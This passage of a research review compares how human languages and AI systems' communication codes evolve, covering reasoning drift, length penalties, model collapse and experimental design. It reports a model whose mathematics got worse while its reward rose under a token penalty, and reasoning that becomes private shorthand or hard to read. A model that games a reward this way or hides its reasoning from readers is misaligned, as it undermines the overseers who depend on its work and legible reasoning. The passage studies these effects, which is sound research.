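Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of making up another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for models that had gone through the same training from a different random start. The gaps remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

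The explanation rests on comparing two models that drifted with one that did not, and these models differ in many other ways. Training on worked solutions also teaches a model to imitate clear human writing, so part of the gap may come from that training improving the writing. The Llama samples are repetitive and sometimes confused, but still readable English.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a larger model from 2025 that learned to reason from rewards for checkable answers, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be drift. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which advanced models performed considerably worse when illegible passages were removed from their reasoning. The passages were therefore useful to the models, but readable reasoning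 might have worked just as well.

### Paying for length

Some training now pushes language models to reduce production effort, although Galke and Raviv concluded in 2024 that the models face no such pressure. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys dozens of methods for shortening reasoning, many of which use fine-tuning or rewards to make a model write less or skip written reasoning on easy questions. Most of the tests used small open models, but one method, AdaCoT, was applied to internal models with up to 150 billion weights.

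Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tested a simple penalty:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

They applied it to a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights that had already learned to reason. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Training steps with the penalty | Mean length (tokens) | Correct on GSM8K | Average reward |
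|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.21 |

The model got worse at mathematics while its reward rose, because using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. Xie and colleagues had trained another version of Llama to answer without any reasoning, and it was right 21% of the time. Under the same penalty, it would have earned an average reward of almost 0.21, nearly as much as the model that reasoned briefly. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents faced a similar choice when the penalty on each symbol became too large.

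Xie and colleagues ran this test as a baseline for their own method, with a single penalty rate and only 50 training steps. It shows the effect of charging too much, not how much accuracy brevity has to cost. Their own reward charges for length only when the answer is correct:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − 0.01 × number of tokens)

A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so a model gains nothing from a short answer that is wrong. The scheduled length penalty in LazImpa had a similar purpose, since it stayed near zero until the agents communicated successfully.

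Their method also replaces some stretches of reasoning with vectors, lists of numbers that the model processes in place of words. Across four sets of mathematics problems, this cut the written reasoning by 58% and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy depended on which text the researchers replaced. In a model with four billion weights, replacing random stretches lowered accuracy on a set of harder problems from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they kept all the numbers as text, accuracy was 51.8%. The words between the numbers were mostly predictable, so the model could do without them.

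People who shorten words still have to be understood by others. A token penalty on reasoning doesn't impose this requirement, so a model can save tokens by using a private shorthand or by doing part of the work outside language. In Kanwal and colleagues' experiment, people who were under pressure to be brief but had no partner used the same short name for both objects. The reward for correct answers keeps a model's reasoning from losing distinctions this completely, but it does not make the text clear to another reader.

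### Training on a model's own output

Developers also train models on text that models wrote, which creates a chain like those in the iterated learning experiments. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides each generation into three phases. A model learns from its predecessor's output, carries out a task to refine what it has learned, and then generates examples for the next model.

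Ren and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same prior and always choose the most probable hypothesis, a long enough chain ends with a single hypothesis. A hypothesis can be anything that connects inputs with outputs, including how concise a writer is or whether they like to rhyme. The final hypothesis is a peak of the prior, as in the earlier chains of Bayesian learners, but only among the hypotheses that the task has not ruled out. The chain can therefore turn a slight preference for correct answers into a strong one, but it can also eliminate a good alternative that started out only slightly less probable. Ren and colleagues argue that learning from a prompt roughly fits these assumptions, and that training a model's weights fits them more loosely.

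The loss of alternatives resembles model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output lose rare forms and become less varied. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. In a reply there the same year, Kenny Smith and colleagues compared it to the human chains, in which languages also lose distinctions when people pass them on without using them to communicate. If the comparison is right, some form of communication should prevent the loss.

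Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this idea over ten generations using the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every learner therefore started with the same knowledge, and only the text passed from one generation to the next.

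The researchers measured structure with a version of TopSim for ordinary sentences, which checks whether sentences with similar roles, such as a giver, a gift and a recipient, also have similar grammar. Human-written text scored 0.43. They kept all the passages in one set of chains. In another, they kept the 70% that a larger model scored as most useful. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Generation | No filter | Filter for usefulness |
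|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not help (the score at generation ten was 0.33), so the filter's benefit came from which passages it kept, not how many.

Without a filter, the models also made English more regular. The number of irregular verb forms fell by 43% over ten generations. Rare forms disappeared first. *Wrung* became *wringed* by the third generation, while *went* lasted much longer. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. Frequent use protected words and constructions,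 as it protects irregular verbs in human languages.

Guo and colleagues treat the rise before the fall as their most important result, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only decline. They attribute the rise to learners reorganising the language into a more systematic form, but a simpler explanation is that the first few generations removed noise from the starting text. To rule this out, they started other chains with artificial text that was already completely regular. Structure still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, a third of the original increase, before falling to 0.33. Removing noise could therefore explain most of the original rise. The fall and the effect of the filter are stronger evidence.

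### How far does the filter stand in for a listener?

The larger model tested whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Text that failed these tests was less likely to reach the next generation. This filter acted only on the training material, as did the one in the 2008 chains.

Filtering differs from conversation, however. The models that wrote the passages had no particular meaning to convey, so nobody could check whether a reader had understood it. They also received no feedback on individual passages and could not rephrase the ones that failed. A closer equivalent of the signalling game would give the writer a set of facts and keep only the passages from which another model could recover them.

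The scoring model may also have favoured text that resembled human writing, since it learned from human writing. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with a scoring model from a different family, Flan-T5, and the final score was 0.47 instead of 0.48. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model family, but Flan-T5 also learned from human text. The filter may have preserved structure partly by reintroducing human preferences in every generation. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with the filter in place.

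Training on checkable answers favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, but it does not test whether another reader could follow that reasoning. If developers trained a chain of models only on their predecessors' correct solutions, selecting for correctness would preserve accuracy but could let the language of the reasoning change from one generation to the next.

The chains in this study were also more extreme than ordinary training, because each generation's output replaced all of the previous text. Guo and colleagues cite research in which adding model-written text to the original human text prevented collapse, with each new model still learning partly from the human text.

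## How can a comparison show which bias is doing the work?

The filter for usefulness in the chains of language models may have preserved structure by serving the same function as a listener or by reintroducing human preferences. This problem arises in any comparison of people with machines, because two learners can arrive at similar languages for different reasons.

### Defaults and added pressures

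Galke and Raviv suggest starting with communicating agents. Some patterns found in human language appear in the agents' codes without any added pressure. When a pattern is missing, researchers add a pressure that people face and the agents do not. If the pattern then appears, that pressure is a candidate explanation for the pattern in human language.

| Pattern in people | Agents by default | What removed the mismatch |
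|---|---|---|
| Word order trades off against case marking | Present | Nothing needed |
| Frequent words are short | Reversed | A penalty on length and an impatient receiver |
| Compositional languages emerge | Unreliable | Resetting some networks |
| Compositional languages help with new meanings | Seemingly absent | A different measure of structure |
| Larger groups create more systematic languages | Absent | Varying the agents' training speeds, or tying each receiver to one sender |

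The table contains two warnings about this method. First, a mismatch can come from the measure rather than from the learner. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, listed generalisation among the mismatches and suggested that agents lacked human memory limits and did not take turns at speaking and listening. Conklin and Smith then traced that mismatch to the way TopSim scores variation, so adding a pressure would not have fixed it. Second, two different changes restored the group-size effect, at least in part, so we cannot infer the cause in people from the success of either one.

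### Sufficient and necessary

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, define when a factor is sufficient or necessary for distinguishing a set of real languages from a set of possible languages that nobody speaks. A factor is sufficient if it separates the two sets on its own. It is necessary if a model with several factors no longer separates them correctly when that factor is removed.

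Almost all the explanations reviewed show only that a factor is sufficient to produce a pattern. Simple words for quantity are an example. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. *Few* supports the reverse inference, but "an even number of" supports neither, and no known language seems to have a simple word for it. Neural networks more easily learn meanings that support one of these inferences, chains of learners drift towards such meanings, and languages that balance simplicity against informativeness have more of them. Each finding could explain the pattern, and none rules out the other explanations.

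The factors are also correlated. A simple vocabulary tends to be easy to learn, to survive transmission and to be efficient, so a near-optimal vocabulary could have arisen in several ways. A background assumption can also reverse a result. In a 2018 model of adjectives such as *tall*, simplicity and accuracy mostly produced meanings unlike real ones. Realistic meanings emerged only when the simulated speakers and listeners reasoned about each other's intentions.

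### A match with the wrong cause

People tend to keep a verb close to the nouns that belong with it. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues, 2026) tests for this tendency in networks that learned an artificial language and then communicated with it, as in NeLLCom. The table gives the total distance, in words, from the verb to each character's name.

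| Sentence | Verb | Phrase order | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase / Tom / Jerry by frozen river | first | short, long | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| chase / Jerry by frozen river / Tom | first | long, short | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| frozen river by Jerry / Tom / chase | last | long, short | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Tom / frozen river by Jerry / chase | last | short, long | 5 + 1 = 6 |

The networks started with equal numbers of short-distance and long-distance sentences. In the verb-first language, 38 of 40 pairs came to prefer short distances after communicating, and the average share of short-distance sentences reached 89%. Noise that hid some words from the listener raised this share by 6 percentage points, and a smaller speaker network raised it by 9. From these results alone, a researcher could have concluded that the human tendency toward short distances appears by default and that noise and limited capacity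 strengthen it.

In the verb-final language, however, the networks came to prefer the longer distances, because they put the short phrase first in both languages. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that a short opening phrase is easier for a recurrent network to produce.

They then rewarded the listener for guessing the meaning after every word, as in LazImpa. Compared with an ordinary listener, this raised the share of short-distance sentences by 35 percentage points with the verb first and by 48 with the verb last. This is better evidence because the effect has the right direction in both languages. However, the same character always carried the longer phrase here, so a single fixed word order also kept distances short. When either character could carry it, ordinary networks fixed the order regardless of distance, whereas people in a 2018 experiment shortened distances even though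 they had to vary the order. The researchers could not get impatient listeners to communicate successfully in that harder setting.

### Choosing settings because the result looks human

Brendon Boldt and David Mortensen's *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* tried to make agents' languages the best possible substitute for human text. They varied up to ten settings of a signalling game, including vocabulary size, message length and learning rate, over 1,171 trials in four main searches. In each trial, they trained a small language model on the agents' messages, using one million tokens in the first search and up to 15 million in later ones. They then trained it further on a little human text and measured how well it predicted more of that text. A search program used the scores to choose the next settings.

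The three best languages scored higher than all earlier emergent languages in the comparison. This is a practical success, but it isn't evidence about why human languages are the way they are, because the researchers selected for that score. A fairer test would use properties that played no part in the selection, and two of these were unlike human language. The agents could vary the length of their messages but always used the maximum. Their symbol frequencies also dropped off sharply, without the long tail of rare words found in human texts. The authors expected this drop because the objects in the game were all equally common.

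The study has some independent evidence from a separate search that chose settings at random. In that search, pairs that communicated more accurately also tended to have more human-like languages, with a correlation of 0.40 in the expected direction. Random choice removes the selection problem, but a setting such as training length could still improve both accuracy and human-likeness.

The same caution applies to Gualdoni and colleagues' best mixture of rewards. It would be more convincing if it also predicted the names for a different set of objects or for a different language.

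### Learners that already know human language

Language models pose an additional problem because their training text already contains the patterns that researchers hope to explain. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes symbolic shorthands that survive if they help a model solve problems correctly with fewer tokens. The paper says that the model's existing linguistic and mathematical habits shape these shorthands, and it does not claim that they are independent of human language. Researchers have four main ways to address this problem.

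| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Memorised vocabulary | Knowledge of how languages work and of the things named |
| Altered languages | Familiar word order or marking | Knowledge of the original language, if the model already had it |
| Random starting languages | Structure in the starting material | The learner's own preferences, whatever their source |
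| Networks trained from scratch | All earlier reading | The network's design and the researchers' choice of objects and rewards |

Gemini may have recognised colour codes despite the invented words. Altered languages work best when researchers train a new model on them. Random starting languages leave a learner's bias in place and may be the best way to expose it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which chains of people learned relationships between two quantities. Whatever relationship a chain started with, within four generations it became a straight line, with both quantities rising together. If a language model's chains did the same, the result would show the model's bias but not whether that bias came from human text.

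A comparison with networks trained from scratch can answer that last question only if everything else stays the same. Small recurrent networks differ from a large language model in design and size as well as training data. A better control would teach the same artificial language to two versions of one design, one with ordinary pre-training and one without. A pattern that appeared only in the pre-trained version would probably come from the pre-training text.

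Experiments with people need controls too. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik warn that adults are already biased towards the universals that researchers want to explain. Their solution is to use simulated learners without those biases, and to test people as a check that the effect is not specific to the simulation.

### Capacity, tokens and prompts

Some differences between learners have nothing to do with the pressures under study. Zhang and colleagues reduced the speaker's capacity by cutting its hidden layer from 512 units to 256. They rejected 128 units because communication suffered, and they also looked for a size at which word order differed stably from that of the larger network. Choosing a size partly because it changes the result makes the effect of capacity look more dependable than it is. The number of units is also a poor way to compare memory across network designs. Networks with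 gates that control what they forget needed only 64 units for the same task and showed no notable effect of noise.

In Boldt and Mortensen's search, the best agent languages scored better than real Hindi, largely because of tokenisation. Their program divided text into tokens by bytes, and the same text took about 470,000 tokens in Mandarin, 900,000 in French and 2.1 million in Hindi. Because the test used the same number of tokens for each language, the model received much less Hindi text. When they divided the text by characters instead, the three languages scored nearly the same.

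The prompt may also affect the result. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, for example, the position of colour in each line may have affected the models' languages. Researchers can check for such effects by repeating an experiment with several wordings and orders. If a result appears with only one prompt, it is not evidence of a general bias in the model.

### Eight combinations

A sound design would give people, newly trained networks and language models the same objects, starting words and measures, and would switch each of the three pressures on and off separately, making eight conditions. Suppose all learners start with a long, unrelated word for each object, and some objects come up much more often than others.

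An experimenter can introduce a pressure for communicative success by having a partner identify the object, for low production effort by penalizing each extra symbol, and for learnability by replacing old learners with new ones who have seen only part of the language. The predictions below follow from the experiments described earlier.

| Success | Effort | New learners | Expected language | What the condition tests |
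|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The starting words, nearly unchanged | The habits a learner has without any added pressure |
| yes | no | no | Long, distinct, unrelated words | Whether being understood creates structure by itself |
| no | yes | no | One short word for everything | Whether effort alone makes only frequent words short |
| no | no | yes | A few words for broad groups | Which distinctions the learner's bias preserves |
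| yes | yes | no | Unrelated words, short for common objects | Whether abbreviation needs new learners |
| yes | no | yes | Compositional words | Whether structure needs a cost for length |
| no | yes | yes | One short word, probably reached quickly | Whether distinctions survive without a partner |
| yes | yes | yes | Compositional words with short exceptions | How regularity and brevity compete |

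The last prediction is the least certain. The compositional Code 1 averaged 2 letters and the irregular Code 3 averaged 1.75, so a mild penalty on length might leave the regular code intact while a heavy one made it irregular. A likely compromise is a vocabulary like English verbs, with irregular forms for the most common meanings and a rule for the rest. To show this, the experiment would need far more than four objects and several penalty levels.

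Each pressure can now be tested four times, once for every setting of the other two. If compositional words appear only in the two conditions that include both pressure for communicative success and new learners, both pressures are necessary in this experiment and effort is not. If they also appear when the same partners stay together, new learners are unnecessary. A pressure may matter in some combinations but not others, and studies that add one pressure at a time cannot detect this.

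Comparing different learners in the same condition helps separate the effects of the situation from those of the learners' biases. If people, networks and language models all change in the same way when a pressure is added, the pressure probably causes most of the change, since the learners have so little else in common. If they differ when new learners are the only pressure, the difference points to their inductive biases. If people and language models agree but new networks do not, the cause could be something that people have and networks lack, or the language models' training on human text. Telling these apart would require the same-design control.

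Experimenters should compare the direction of the effects rather than their size, because a delay of 1.2 seconds per letter, a penalty in a training loss and a score in a prompt have no common unit. They should also record in advance which languages count as human-like, what measure they will use and what would count as failure. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that researchers can otherwise adjust the set of unspoken languages until the results support their favoured explanation.

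### How much of the design exists?

Kanwal and colleagues tested people in the four conditions without new learners, using two objects and names of fixed length. The 2008 and 2015 chain experiments cover two more conditions, with different objects and procedures. Together, these experiments leave out the two conditions in which new learners arrive and longer names take more effort. Carlsson and colleagues tested networks with new learners alone, communication alone and both together, but the networks' words had no length.

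Galke and Raviv noted in 2024 that researchers had only separately tested laziness and impatience, varying training speeds, and ties between senders and receivers. Newer studies combine some pressures, but not all of the ones Galke and Raviv listed. Zhang and colleagues combined impatience with noise and found that noise added little. Toquebiau and colleagues crossed two social factors in groups of ten networks describing photographs of faces. The table shows how often two agents used the same symbol for the same photograph, with communicative success in brackets.

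| Imitation of speakers | Agents alternate roles | Agents only speak or only listen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (99%) | 14% (89%) |
| Weak | 83% (97%) | 19% (86%) |
| Strong | 87% (89%) | 34% (77%) |

The gap between 83% and 14% therefore combines two changes, alternating roles and weak imitation. Alternating roles alone adds 54 points and weak imitation alone adds 5, but together they add 69, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. Strong imitation makes agents more alike but less successful at communicating, so agreement on a word doesn't guarantee that they understand each other.

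*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compared two pressures on one task, in which agents had to communicate about physical properties they could not see directly. Iterated learning in a population produced compositional codes in 43 of 80 runs, while a version of LazImpa, which adds a pressure for efficiency, produced none. This suggests that pressure for efficiency does not replace the effect of teaching the code to new learners. However, the comparison is a weak test of production effort, because every message had two symbols and the penalty was on the variety of symbols rather than on length.

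Running all eight conditions with people would be expensive. It would take 660 participants to run ten chains of ten generations in each condition with new learners, and ten pairs or individuals in each of the others. Networks are cheaper, so researchers could run the full design on them first, publish the predictions, and then recruit people for the conditions in which the explanations predict different results. It would be best to start with the two conditions that combine new learners with words that take effort to produce.
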